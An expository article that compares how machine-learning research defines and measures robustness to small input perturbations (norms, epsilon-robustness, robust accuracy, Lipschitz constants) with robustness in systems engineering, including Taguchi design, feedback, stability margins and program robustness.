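# Robustness of machine-learning models to small input perturbations, compared with robustness in systems engineering

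## What a claim of robustness has to specify

A machine-learning model is a function with internal numbers that a training program has fitted to examples. Researchers call it robust when small changes to its input leave its output nearly unchanged. Systems engineers use the word more broadly, for a system that keeps working despite invalid inputs, stress or variation in its parts. Either kind of claim can be tested only if it specifies which changes count, how large they may be and what has to stay the same. The terms for specifying these are easiest to learn on image classifiers, and they apply to any model whose input is a list of numbers.

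### Scores, margins and the size of a change

A classifier assigns its input to one of a fixed set of classes. The input, written x, is a list of d numbers. For a greyscale photograph these are the brightness values of the pixels, usually on a scale where 0 means black and 1 means white. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with provable robustness, split the classifier's work into two steps. A score function F computes one number for each class, and the classifier then outputs the class with the highest score:

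f(x) = arg maxᵢ Fᵢ(x)

The margin is the gap between the two highest scores. If a photograph scores 4.1 for "cat", 3.8 for "dog" and 0.2 for "lorry", the output is "cat" and the margin is 0.3. Scores change smoothly as the input changes, but the predicted class changes abruptly where two scores tie for highest. The inputs where this happens form the decision boundary. With only two classes, the sign of the difference between their scores, F = F₁ − F₂, determines the predicted class. The boundary is then the set of inputs with F(x) = 0, and the margin is the absolute value of F(x).

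A very simple classifier of this two-class kind is useful for working things out by hand. Its input is an image of 100 by 100 pixels, so d = 10,000, and every pixel value lies between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the products:

F(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀₀

Suppose a linear classifier multiplies each pixel value in an image by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. The sign of the total determines the class. If an image is classified correctly with a score of 0.5, no single pixel matters much, since turning one from black to white moves the score by 0.01, a fiftieth of the margin. How close the image is to a change of class therefore depends on what many small changes can do together, and on how one measures their combined size.

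A perturbation, written δ, is a list of d changes, one for each input value, so that the model sees x + δ instead of x. The survey Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, includes two measures of its size that recur throughout the field. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value:

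‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²)  and  ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|

A claim of robustness to "small" perturbations has to name the norm, because the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms can rank the same pair of perturbations differently. Changing every one of 10,000 pixels by 0.01 gives an ℓ2 norm of 1, because the squared changes sum to 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1, and an ℓ∞ norm of 0.01. Changing only one pixel, from black (0) to white (1), also gives an ℓ2 norm of 1, but its ℓ∞ norm is 1, a hundred times larger. A person would probably miss the faint change across the whole image and might well spot the white dot.

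### Robustness at one input, and over many

Given a norm and a perturbation budget ε, the largest size of perturbation that the claim covers, Brau and colleagues define a classifier as ε-robust at an input x if

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Robustness means that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction. The claim is hard to establish mainly because it covers infinitely many perturbations, and one exception disproves it.

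To get a single figure for a whole model, researchers ask how often it is both right and robust. With X for an input drawn at random and Y for its correct class, the robust accuracy is

Acc(f, ε) = P( f(X) = Y and f is ε-robust at X ).

Suppose a model classifies 950 of 1,000 test images correctly and is also ε-robust on 600 of those 950. Its ordinary accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 60%. The two are equal at ε = 0, and robust accuracy can only fall or stay level as ε grows, so a robust accuracy reported without ε and the norm carries almost no information. Researchers usually cannot compute the exact value for large networks, so published figures tend to be bounds.

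Correctness is a separate condition from ε-robustness, which requires only that the prediction stay the same near the input. Brau and colleagues point out that a model that favours the wrong class by a wide margin will predict that class throughout the input's neighbourhood, and a proof of robustness there establishes only that the wrong prediction doesn't change.

Robust accuracy does not count such cases, but it also assumes that no perturbation within the budget changes the correct answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this assumption on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They used a model that was mathematically guaranteed, on 87% of the test images, to output the correct digit under any alteration that changed no pixel value by more than 0.4. They then produced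 images within that limit that were meant to look like a different digit to a person. The model's output matched the human label on 60% of the images altered by a program and 12% of those altered by hand. The guarantee still held, because the model kept outputting the original digit after the image had changed into a different one.

These percentages come from images constructed to cause errors, and 0.4 is a large budget on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which anyone had achieved strong robustness in such norms, so the figures don't measure how often the problem arises elsewhere. They do show that a budget can be too large. Each input has a smallest change that alters its correct class, and a model that is robust beyond that size must misclassify some inputs. Changing the measure of distance is not an easy fix, because Tramèr and colleagues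 prove that constructing a measure which always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly.

### Everywhere or at one point, always or usually

Researchers call ε-robustness local because it describes a model at one input. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) explains why no useful classifier can be ε-robust at every input. Any classifier that outputs more than one class has a decision boundary. Some inputs lie arbitrarily close to that boundary, so a tiny perturbation can change the model's prediction for them.

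They fix this by letting the model abstain, which it does by outputting ⊥. They call a model globally ε-robust if, for any two inputs at most ε apart, it gives both the same class or abstains on at least one. A strip of abstentions then separates the classes. One way to build such a model is to take an ordinary classifier and return its answer only where that answer is provably ε/2-robust. If two inputs at most ε apart both get answers, the point halfway between them is within ε/2 of each, so both answers must match the classifier's output at that point, and therefore each other. A model that abstained on every input would also satisfy the definition, so a claim of global robustness means little without the share of inputs that the model still answers correctly.

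Other authors use "global" differently. Zhang and colleagues require that the model's output differ by no more than a fixed amount between any two nearby inputs. Others use the word for a statistical profile of local results over a test set, and *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) reports no agreed definition. The ambiguity matters in practice because, as *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) argues, proving robustness at selected inputs does not establish it at any others. Robust accuracy on a test set is evidence about inputs like those in the test set.

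All of these are worst-case notions, in which a single bad perturbation counts as much as a million. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, illustrate what that leaves out with two inputs, A and B. Around A the model classifies 99% of the neighbouring points correctly, around B only 1%. In the worst-case sense the model fails at both. Yet at B almost any random disturbance produces an error, while at A one would have to go looking for it. Han and colleagues therefore measure the probability that the prediction survives random noise:

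p(x) = P( f(x + δ) = f(x) ), with δ drawn at random.

They mostly assume Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ for each input value. For a two-class linear classifier, such as the one with 10,000 pixels, the probability has a short formula. The noise changes the score F(x) by a random amount with standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, where w is the list of weights, and the prediction stays the same unless the score changes sign. This gives p(x) = Φ(|F(x)| / (σ‖w‖₂)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Deep networks have no such exact formula. The simplest method is to classify many noisy copies of the input and count how many keep the original prediction. For common image networks, Han and colleagues found that the estimate took around 10,000 copies per image to stabilize.

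Robustness to worst-case perturbations and robustness to random noise can differ greatly. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) starts from the observation that classifiers which fail under worst-case perturbations cope comparatively well with random noise. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) quantifies the gap for linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights, finding that they can withstand random noise of the order of √d times the distance to the decision boundary, where d is the number of input values. A test with random noise therefore reveals less about a model's worst case as the number of input values grows.

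The right measure for a robustness claim depends on where the perturbations come from. Brau and colleagues note that damaging perturbations take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance unless they are large. A worst-case guarantee against attacks also covers accidental noise of the same size, though it may be far stricter than necessary for such noise. An average-case figure is no assurance against an attacker who searches for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the model errs on them.

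### Target, modifier, domain and tolerance

Legislators have faced the same difficulty. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of robustness but gives no metric or threshold. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) reviewed the available definitions. The familiar one, that small changes in input cause small changes in output, does not specify which changes, which output or how much stability. The only international standard on the subject that the EU had adopted when they wrote describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no finite set of tests could show.

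Tamponi and colleagues build on Freiesleben and Grote's 2023 philosophical analysis, which treats robustness as a relation with four parts. The target is the thing that has to stay stable, and the modifier is the thing that changes. The domain is the set of changes to the modifier that the claim covers. The tolerance is how far the target may move before the claim fails. A target is robust to a modifier if no intervention within the domain shifts the target by more than the tolerance. The word "intervention" makes this a causal claim about what would happen to the target if someone or something changed the modifier.

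The definition of ε-robustness specifies every part of this scheme. The target is the predicted class at x, the modifier is the input, the domain is every perturbation of size up to ε in a stated norm, and the tolerance is zero. Claims about deployed models usually specify these parts more loosely, as in these two cases, where the tolerances are invented for illustration.

| Part of the claim | Image classifier under pixel noise | Medical model moved to a new hospital |
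|---|---|---|
| Target | Share of test images classified correctly | Share of diseased patients whose disease the model detects |
| Modifier | The pixel values of each test image | The patients and scanners that supply the inputs |
| Domain | Gaussian noise up to a stated standard deviation | The scanner models, radiation doses and patient groups of named hospitals |
| Tolerance | A fall of at most 2 percentage points | A fall of at most half a percentage point |

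The pixel-noise case follows an example in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026). That paper's definition of a robustness claim has nearly the same four parts, plus the object under assessment, which may be a model alone or the larger system around it. The hospital's tolerance is tighter because the stakes are higher. *Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024) compares clinical decision support with a spam filter in the same way.

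A simple score for such claims is the accuracy on changed data divided by the accuracy on clean data. A model that drops from 90% to 81% scores 0.9. A model that gets 60% on both scores a perfect 1, even though that accuracy would be too low for most hospitals. Because the score only measures stability relative to clean accuracy, someone still has to check that the clean accuracy is good enough.

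The two columns of the table also differ in the kind of change involved. Under pixel noise, every altered image has an original, so one can subtract the original to obtain δ and measure its norm. At the new hospital, the scans come from different patients and are not altered versions of the old scans, so no value of ε describes the change. Researchers call this a distribution shift, meaning that the inputs come from a different population than the training data. The relation between a scan and the correct diagnosis may also have changed, for instance if the disease takes another form among the new patients. Authors define the term slightly differently, and Han and colleagues count Gaussian noise as one type of distribution shift. But moderate noise leaves the original labels usable, whereas testing the medical model requires new scans with new diagnoses. Owotogbe and colleagues stress that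 evidence gathered under one kind of change does not establish robustness under another. A model with high robust accuracy against small pixel changes may still do badly on images from an unfamiliar scanner.

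## How systems engineering defines and measures robustness

Systems engineers design aircraft, power grids, factories and large software systems as wholes. They have to allow for changes such as worn parts, bad weather and operators' mistakes as well as altered inputs, so they define robustness broadly. Different branches of the field measure it differently.

### Three definitions

The Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge (SEBoK), an online reference work, lists three alternative definitions of robustness in its entry *Robustness (glossary)* (2025). The first comes from ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765 (2017), a vocabulary that two international standards organizations publish jointly with the engineers' association IEEE. It defines robustness as how far a system or one of its parts still functions correctly despite "invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions", with cross-references to error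 tolerance and fault tolerance. In a 2016 guide to resilient design, Scott Jackson described robustness as an inherent strength that lets a system "withstand external demands without degradation or loss of functionality". John Brtis of MITRE, a non-profit research organization, defined it in the same year as "the ability to resist capability degradations under adverse conditions".

A system can be robust under one of these definitions and not under another. Suppose a pumping station delivers 100 litres a second in normal weather and 95 during a flood. The station is not robust by Jackson's definition, because its output has degraded, but it is fairly robust by Brtis's, because it has resisted most of the loss. Its robustness by the ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765 definition depends on the specification. If the contract requires 90 litres a second, the station still functions correctly.

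The definitions also differ in the causes they cover. Read literally, Jackson's "external demands" exclude bearing wear inside the pump, while Brtis's "adverse conditions" could include it. None of the definitions specifies the size of the disturbance or a limit on the loss. Engineers set both when they apply a particular method, as four groups of methods show.

### Taguchi's robust design

Manufacturers can't make every copy of a product identical or control everything that happens to it. Genichi Taguchi, a Japanese engineer, developed a way of choosing designs that vary little under such conditions, and many American companies adopted it from the early 1980s. *Taguchi Analysis*, a review of the method, starts from the cost of missing a target:

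loss(Y) = k(Y − T)²

The loss from a part is k(Y − T)², where Y is the measured value of a quality characteristic, such as a shaft's diameter, T is its target, and k converts the squared deviation into money. Traditional inspection checked only whether a part lay within its specification limits. Suppose those limits are 5 units either side of the target. If a factory's parts are spread evenly between the limits, every part passes, and the mean squared deviation is 25/3, or about 8.3. If another factory's parts follow a normal distribution centered on the target with a standard deviation of 5/3, about 3 in 1,000 fall outside the limits, but the mean squared deviation is 2.8, so the average loss is a third as large.

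Taguchi divided the variables that affect a product into control factors and noise factors. Control factors are those the manufacturer can set cheaply, such as the amount of adhesive or the mixing speed. Noise factors are those that are impossible or too expensive to control, such as the humidity in the factory or differences between batches of an ingredient. Some control settings make the product less sensitive to the noise factors, and the purpose of the experiment is to find them.

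The experimenter lists the combinations of control settings in one table, the inner array, and the combinations of noise conditions in another, the outer array, and tests every control combination under every noise combination. With three control factors and two noise factors, each at two levels, that takes 8 × 4 = 32 runs. The number of runs grows quickly as factors are added, so experimenters often test only a balanced fraction of the combinations. For example, five control factors at two levels have 32 combinations, but testing a quarter of them, 8, can be enough.

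For a characteristic with a target value, the experimenter scores each control combination by its signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels (dB):

SN = 10·log₁₀(mean² / variance)

A design with mean output 10 and standard deviation 1 scores 10·log₁₀(100) = 20 dB. Halving the standard deviation to 0.5 raises the score to 10·log₁₀(400), or 26 dB. But a design with mean 20 and standard deviation 1 also scores 26 dB, although its output varies as much as the first design's.

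The ratio makes sense when the spread grows in proportion to the mean. Write the mean as μ and the standard deviation as cμ, where c is a constant that depends on the design. Leaving out the factor k, the expected loss is

(μ − T)² + c²μ²

which is smallest at μ = T/(1 + c²), where it equals T²c²/(1 + c²). This minimum falls as c falls, and the signal-to-noise ratio, 10·log₁₀(1/c²), depends on c alone. The engineer can therefore work in two steps: first choose the settings that maximize the ratio, then use a control factor that moves only the mean to bring the output to its best level. For a target of 10, reducing c from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts the minimum loss from 0.99 to 0.25. If the spread doesn't grow with the mean, this argument fails, and a high ratio may simply reflect a high mean.

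Taguchi's ratio is an average-case measure. The experimenter usually sets a noise factor at one standard deviation above and below its mean, so that the trial reflects ordinary production. A rare combination of conditions that ruins the product affects the ratio only if the outer array includes it. In this respect the ratio resembles a classifier's accuracy under random noise.

### Feedback

A Taguchi design keeps its settings fixed regardless of the noise. A feedback system instead measures its output while running and uses the measurement to correct that output.

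An electronic amplifier is the classic case. Suppose it multiplies its input by A = 1,000, but this gain drifts as the amplifier heats up and ages. An engineer adds a circuit that takes a fraction β = 0.1 of the output y and subtracts it from the incoming signal r. The amplifier now receives r − βy, so

y = A(r − βy), which gives y/r = A/(1 + Aβ) = 1000/101 ≈ 9.90.

This ratio is the closed-loop gain. If the amplifier loses 20% of its own gain, A falls to 800 and the closed-loop gain becomes 800/81 ≈ 9.88, a loss of about 0.25%. The loss is this small because when the output drops, less is subtracted from the incoming signal, so the amplifier's input rises and makes up nearly all of the difference. Without feedback, the output would fall by the full 20%.

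In general, the loop's percentage loss of gain equals the amplifier's percentage loss divided by 1 + A′β, where A′ is the amplifier's gain after the loss. Here that is 20% divided by 81, or about 0.25%. A larger A therefore protects the loop's gain better, even when the exact value of A is uncertain.

Feedback makes the circuit robust to changes in A, but it reduces the gain from 1,000 to 9.9 and leaves the circuit sensitive to changes in β. If β is 1% too low, the closed-loop gain rises to 10.0, an error of 1% that the feedback does not correct. Engineers accept this because β usually depends on resistors, which they can make much more stable than an amplifier.

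### Stability margins and worst-case gain

The amplifier calculation assumes that the correction takes effect instantly. In practice it is delayed, and a strong correction that arrives late can add to the error it was meant to remove. The output may then swing back and forth by growing amounts, which engineers call instability.

The gain margin of a feedback loop is the factor by which its gain can rise before the loop becomes unstable. For example, suppose a controller measures an error once a second and is designed to remove half of it each time. If the motor that makes the correction is m times as strong as the designer assumed, each step multiplies the error by 1 − 0.5m. At m = 1 the error halves every second. At m = 3 the factor is −0.5, so each correction overshoots, but the error still shrinks. Above m = 4 the factor is below −1 and the overshoots grow, so the gain margin is 4, or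 about 12 dB (20·log₁₀ of the ratio). If each measurement is one second old when the controller uses it, the gain margin drops to 2, or about 6 dB.

The phase margin describes how much extra delay the loop can tolerate. Engineers find the frequency at which an oscillation returns from one trip round the loop at its original size, then calculate how much later it could return before it sustained itself. They express this delay as an angle, with 360° for a full cycle. With up-to-date measurements and a motor of the assumed strength, the loop above has a phase margin of about 75°, which corresponds to 2.6 seconds at that frequency. It stays stable when its measurements are two seconds old but not when they are three seconds old.

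Each margin changes one thing and holds the other constant. A loop can have comfortable gain and phase margins and still become unstable when a small change in gain and a small delay occur together. Robust control, a branch of control theory, deals with this by proving results for a whole set of possible systems at once. Its basic measure is the worst-case gain, the largest ratio of output size to input size over all input signals:

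γ(H) = max ‖H(u)‖ / ‖u‖, over all signals u other than zero.

Engineers often measure the size of a signal by its ℓ2 norm, summing the squares over time instead of over pixels.

The small-gain theorem uses this measure to show when a loop is safe. Let M be the part of the loop that the engineer has modelled and Δ the unknown error in the model. An outside signal u enters the loop, passes through M and then Δ, and returns to the starting point, where the total signal is e = u + Δ(M(e)). By the definition of worst-case gain,

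‖e‖ ≤ ‖u‖ + γ(Δ)γ(M)‖e‖.

If the product γ(Δ)γ(M) is below 1, rearranging gives

‖e‖ ≤ ‖u‖ / (1 − γ(Δ)γ(M)).

The signal in the loop therefore stays bounded. (A full proof applies the inequality first to signals cut off at a finite time, since otherwise ‖e‖ might be infinite.) If M has a worst-case gain of 4, the loop is stable for every model error with a gain below 0.25. For an error with a gain of 0.2, the product of the two gains is 0.8, so the signal in the loop is at most five times the outside signal.

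The theorem is useful because the engineer needs no further details about Δ. Like a claim of ε-robustness, it covers infinitely many cases by limiting their size. It can also be very conservative. The feedback amplifier has a product of 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 and fails the test by a wide margin, even though its feedback reduces errors, because the theorem doesn't account for whether the returning signal adds to the original or cancels it. But the limit is exact when the system is linear and the engineer knows only the error's size, so some error with a gain of 0.25 would destabilize the loop.

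Control engineers learned in the 1970s that a controller could be optimal and still have almost no margin. A linear-quadratic (LQ) regulator minimizes a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared control effort, using measurements of every variable that describes the system's state. It is guaranteed to remain stable at any gain above half its design value and to have a phase margin of at least 60°. Most real controllers have only a few noisy measurements, so a linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator adds a Kalman filter, an algorithm that estimates the unmeasured variables and is optimal when the noise is Gaussian.

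Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, asked what margins the combination guarantees. The whole abstract reads: "There are none." The proof is a counterexample with two state variables, one control signal and one measurement. Its design depends on two numbers: q, the weight on deviations, and s, the strength of the random disturbances. Suppose the actual control gain is m times the value the designer used. With a = 2 + √(4 + q) and b = 2 + √(4 + s), the loop can be stable only if

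m < 1 + 1/(ab).

At q = s = 1, the product ab is about 17.9, so raising the gain 6% above its design value makes the system unstable. At q = s = 10,000, raising the gain by about 0.01% or lowering it by 1% makes the system unstable. Increasing q and s further makes the margins arbitrarily small.

In this example, putting a lower weight on control effort or assuming a larger disturbance reduces the margins, although Doyle notes that engineers had often regarded both as ways to improve sensitivity. The problem can also occur in systems that are stable without control. Doyle advises designers to test the margins of each LQG design and suggests adding fictitious noise when designing the filter, which gives up some optimality to gain robustness.

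An LQG regulator minimizes the average cost for its designer's model of the system, but the counterexample shows that this guarantees nothing about systems very close to that model. Similarly, training a machine-learning model usually minimizes the average error on a set of examples, which doesn't guarantee anything about slightly different inputs.

### Robustness testing and robust programs

In software, the disturbance is often an input that the programmer did not expect. Robustness testing supplies such inputs on purpose. Ballista, a tool developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, tests the functions of an operating system by calling them with combinations of valid and exceptional values, such as an invalid memory address or a reference to a missing file. Fuzzing, which is less selective, uses a program to generate large numbers of random or slightly corrupted inputs, run the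 software on each, and record every crash or hang.

Testers can use these methods without knowing the right output for each input, because a crash is wrong under almost any specification. Silent failures are harder to find. If a date function accepts 31 February and returns 3 March without a warning, a tester must know how the function should treat impossible dates to tell whether this is an error. The correct response to an invalid input is often to reject it and report why.

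Neither method covers valid inputs that are slightly inaccurate, such as readings from a noisy sensor. In *Continuity and Robustness of Programs*, Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman (2012) argue that a program can give the correct output for every input and still respond to a tiny measurement error with a completely different output. They therefore require robustness in addition to correctness. A program is K-Lipschitz if changing its input by some amount changes its output by at most K times that amount. In *Proving Programs Robust*, by Chaudhuri, Gulwani and colleagues, K can depend on the size of the input, such as the length of a list, but not on the values in it.

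Chaudhuri and colleagues show that a program can meet such a guarantee even when a tiny change to its input makes it take a different branch. Most programs contain branches of the form "if this condition holds, do one thing, otherwise do another". The software engineer David Parnas had blamed the difficulty of writing reliable software on the discontinuity of the functions that programs compute. Sorting algorithms contain many branches, yet sorting is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm, which measures a change to a list by the largest change to any item. For example, the list (5, 2, 4) sorts to (2, 4, 5). Changing the list to (4.2, 2.8, 4.9) moves each item by at most 0.9 and reverses the order of the first and last numbers, but the sorted result, (2.8, 4.2, 4.9), differs from the old one by at most 0.8 per item.

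A program can be robust in one output but not in another. Suppose one route to a destination takes 10.0 minutes and another takes 10.1. A 0.2-minute delay on the first route raises the shortest travel time by only 0.1 minutes but changes the recommended route entirely. For a road network with N links, the shortest travel time is N-Lipschitz, because each link can contribute at most one unit of change, while the recommended route is not K-Lipschitz for any K. A classifier's scores and its predicted class differ in the same way.

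Chaudhuri and colleagues' method for proving a program robust first checks that the program is continuous, meaning that arbitrarily small changes to the input cause only arbitrarily small changes to the output. For a branch, both alternatives must be continuous and must give the same result wherever a small change could switch between them. Their example program returns x/2 if x is greater than 2 and −5x + 11 otherwise. Both formulas give 1 at x = 2, so the output does not jump. The steepest slope on either side has size 5, so the program is 5-Lipschitz. If the second formula were −5x + 12, the output would jump from 2 to 1 at the branch, and the program would not be K-Lipschitz for any K.

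Continuity alone is a weaker guarantee. The exponential function eˣ is continuous, but near x = 20 an input error of 0.01 changes its output by almost 5 million.

A largely automatic version of the method proved 11 of 13 standard algorithms continuous and found the best possible K for 9 of those 11. All 13 were in fact 1-Lipschitz or N-Lipschitz. For the Bellman–Ford shortest-path algorithm, the method could prove only K = N², although the true value is N, and for another shortest-path algorithm its bound grew exponentially. It could not verify Quick Sort. A failed or loose proof therefore doesn't show that a program is fragile. Proofs about large neural networks have the same difficulty.

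### The AI standards, and the two fields compared

Standards bodies have applied the engineering vocabulary to AI. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, a technical report on neural networks (ISO/IEC, 2021), defines robustness as the "ability of an AI system to maintain its level of performance under ...". According to a note, the report mainly concerns circumstances in the input data, such as a change of domain, but the definition also covers hardware failure. The report's procedure begins by stating the robustness goals and the metrics for judging them. The report groups the available methods into statistical tests on datasets, formal proofs over a range of inputs, and empirical methods such as field trials, and treats the result of each as a partial indicator.

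The quality model ISO/IEC 25059 (ISO/IEC, 2023) classes robustness as a sub-characteristic of reliability. Its definition replaces "performance" with "functional correctness", and the circumstances under which a system should maintain this include unseen, biased, adversarial and invalid inputs. The standard notes that machine-learning systems usually have some error rate even in normal operation, so a system is robust if it maintains its level of correctness, whatever that level was. The draft second edition, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), keeps this definition and lists robustness under reliability beside availability, fault tolerance and recoverability. Voting on the draft closed in March 2026.

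These definitions are broad enough to include ε-robustness, the requirement that no perturbation within a stated limit changes a model's prediction. The table compares this requirement with the engineering methods.

| Notion | What varies | Who or what chooses the variation | What must be preserved | Is there a specification of correct behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taguchi's robust design | Noise factors, such as humidity or a batch of material | The experimenter in the trial, chance in production | A quality characteristic close to its target | Yes, the target value |
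| Feedback amplifier | The amplifier's gain | Heat, ageing and manufacturing differences | The closed-loop gain | Yes, the intended gain |
| Stability margins and the small-gain theorem | The controlled system, compared with its model | Physical causes, with the analysis covering the worst case within a bound | Stability of the loop | Yes, signals must stay bounded |
| Robustness testing | The inputs to a program | A test program, from a list or at random | Operation without crashes, and proper error reports | In part: crashes are always errors, but other cases need documentation |
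| K-Lipschitz program | Input values, such as sensor readings | Measurement error, with the proof covering every possible change | Output within K times the input change | Usually, but the property doesn't depend on it |
| ε-robustness | The input values of one example | Chance or an attacker, with the claim covering the worst case within the budget | The predicted class | No, only labels for particular examples |

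The two fields are most alike in their use of worst-case gain. If a model's score can change by at most K times the size of a perturbation, a large enough margin guarantees that the predicted class stays the same. Engineers use the same kind of reasoning to show that a control loop is stable. However, they often define gain as the size of the output divided by the size of the input, while robustness to perturbations requires a bound on the change in output divided by the change in input. The worst-case values of these two ratios are equal in a linear system but can differ enormously in a non-linear one. For example, a device that outputs 0 for inputs up to 1 and outputs 1 for anything larger has a gain of at most 1, because its output never exceeds its input in magnitude. Yet the smallest increase from an input of 1 makes the output jump to 1, so the ratio of output change to input change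 has no upper limit.

A deeper difference is that image classifiers lack a full specification. An engineer can state in advance what a sorting program must do with any list, or how much water a pump must deliver in a flood, but nobody has written down the correct class for every possible image. Researchers instead assume that a slightly altered image keeps its original label. The altered digits of Tramèr and colleagues show that this assumption can fail when the budget is large. A specification may also require behaviour to change. For example, a program that rejects a damaged file with an error message is robust in the engineering sense, whereas an ordinary ε-robust classifier must return the same class for every input within the budget.

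Feedback, the engineers' most effective remedy, is also harder to apply to a classifier. The amplifier circuit corrects its errors by continuously comparing its output with the incoming signal. When a classifier labels a new image, there is usually no correct label to compare with, so it can't correct its errors this way. A larger system around the model may be able to get such feedback, for example from a second sensor or a human reviewer.

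Finally, unlike heat and wear, an attacker can study a classifier and choose a perturbation that exploits its weaknesses. A worst-case bound, such as the small-gain theorem's, holds even if an attacker chooses the disturbance, as long as the disturbance stays within the stated size. Taguchi's ratio is calculated from a sample of ordinary conditions, so it can be high even when a deliberate search would find a combination of conditions that makes the product fail.

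## Measuring sensitivity

Proving that a small perturbation has a small effect requires measuring how strongly a model's output responds to changes in its input. Standards bodies have a name for this response, and mathematicians measure it in several ways.

### Stability and sensitivity in the standards

*Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC 24029-2, 2023), a standard on formal proofs, defines stability and sensitivity. Stability is the extent to which a network's output remains the same when its inputs change. Sensitivity is the extent to which the output varies, so a more sensitive network is less stable.

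According to the explanatory note on stability, a more stable network is less likely to change its output when the input changes are noise. According to the note on sensitivity, a more sensitive network is "less likely to change its outputs when input changes are informative". This appears to contradict the definition of sensitivity above it, since a network whose output varies more should be more likely to change it. "Less" is probably a slip for "more". With that correction, the two notes describe a model that ignores noise and responds to information, as one would want.

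The definition of sensitivity is still unsettled. *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC draft 24029-3, 2025), which covers statistical methods, describes sensitivity as the ability to produce outputs "within a certain neighborhood" when the inputs vary, or as the resulting variation in the model's confidence. Under the first description, a highly sensitive model has outputs that change little, which is the opposite of the usual meaning. The 2023 definition is closer to the mathematical measures.

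Under the 2023 standard, a developer can make a stability claim in two ways, by stating that the output varies by less than a threshold or by stating how large a region of inputs leaves the output unchanged. Either claim must hold over a whole domain of inputs, so checking a set of test examples is not enough. A sensitivity analysis determines how much the output varies and which inputs can cause the variation. The developer then compares the result with existing knowledge of the task.

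### Gradients, Jacobians and condition numbers

For a single score F, the gradient ∇F(x) lists the slope of the score with respect to each input value. It predicts the effect of a very small perturbation:

F(x + δ) ≈ F(x) + ∇F(x)·δ

The dot product multiplies each change by its slope and adds up the results. Among perturbations of Euclidean length ε, the one that points along the gradient has the largest predicted effect, ε‖∇F(x)‖₂. If each input value may instead move by up to ε, the largest predicted effect comes from moving every value by the full ε, up if its slope is positive and down if it is negative. That gives ε‖∇F(x)‖₁, where the ℓ1 norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values.

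In the linear classifier with 10,000 pixels, the slope for each pixel is its weight, +0.01 or −0.01. The ℓ2 norm of the gradient is √(10,000 × 0.0001) = 1, and its ℓ1 norm is 10,000 × 0.01 = 100.

A model with several scores has a gradient for each of them. These gradients are the rows of the Jacobian J(x), a matrix with one row per class and one column per input value. Its spectral norm, ‖J‖₂, is the largest factor by which it can stretch a perturbation. Its Frobenius norm, ‖J‖_F, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A perturbation of length ε in a random direction produces a root-mean-square change in the scores of about ε‖J‖_F/√d. Both norms are 1 for the linear classifier, so a perturbation of length 0.5 can change its score by 0.5 in the worst direction but by only about 0.005 in a typical one.

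Gradients and Jacobians describe a model's behavior only very close to a given input. Suppose a score depends on a single input x, stays at 0.5 for every x up to 0.3, and then falls with a slope of −10. At x = 0.29 the gradient is zero, which suggests that the input has no effect, but the score reaches zero at x = 0.35, only 0.06 away.

Numerical analysts often prefer to compare percentages. The relative condition number is the largest ratio of the relative change in the output to the relative change in the input, for very small changes:

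κ(x) = ‖J(x)‖ · ‖x‖ / ‖F(x)‖

Suppose the 10,000-pixel image is mostly mid-grey, so its ℓ2 norm is about 50. If the score is 0.5, the condition number is 1 × 50/0.5 = 100, so a 1% change in the image can change the score by 100%. Like the Jacobian it is computed from, the condition number does not reflect a steep slope a little further away.

### Lipschitz constants

A Lipschitz constant covers changes of any size. For a chosen norm, L is the smallest number for which

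‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′.

This is the K-Lipschitz property of programs applied to a model's scores, and a control engineer would call L a worst-case gain. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) relate L to the gradient in their review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. For a single differentiable score, L is the largest gradient norm in the domain, provided the domain contains the straight line between any two of its points. For perturbations measured in ℓ∞, the gradient norm is ℓ1. The linear classifier therefore has L = 1 in ℓ2 and L = 100 in ℓ∞. The score that is flat up to 0.3 has L = 10, even though its gradient at 0.29 is zero.

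A global Lipschitz constant depends on the point in the whole domain where the model's output changes fastest, which may be an image of static that no camera would produce. A local constant covers only pairs of inputs within a given region, such as a ball around one photograph. It is never larger than the global constant and is often much smaller, but each photograph requires a new calculation.

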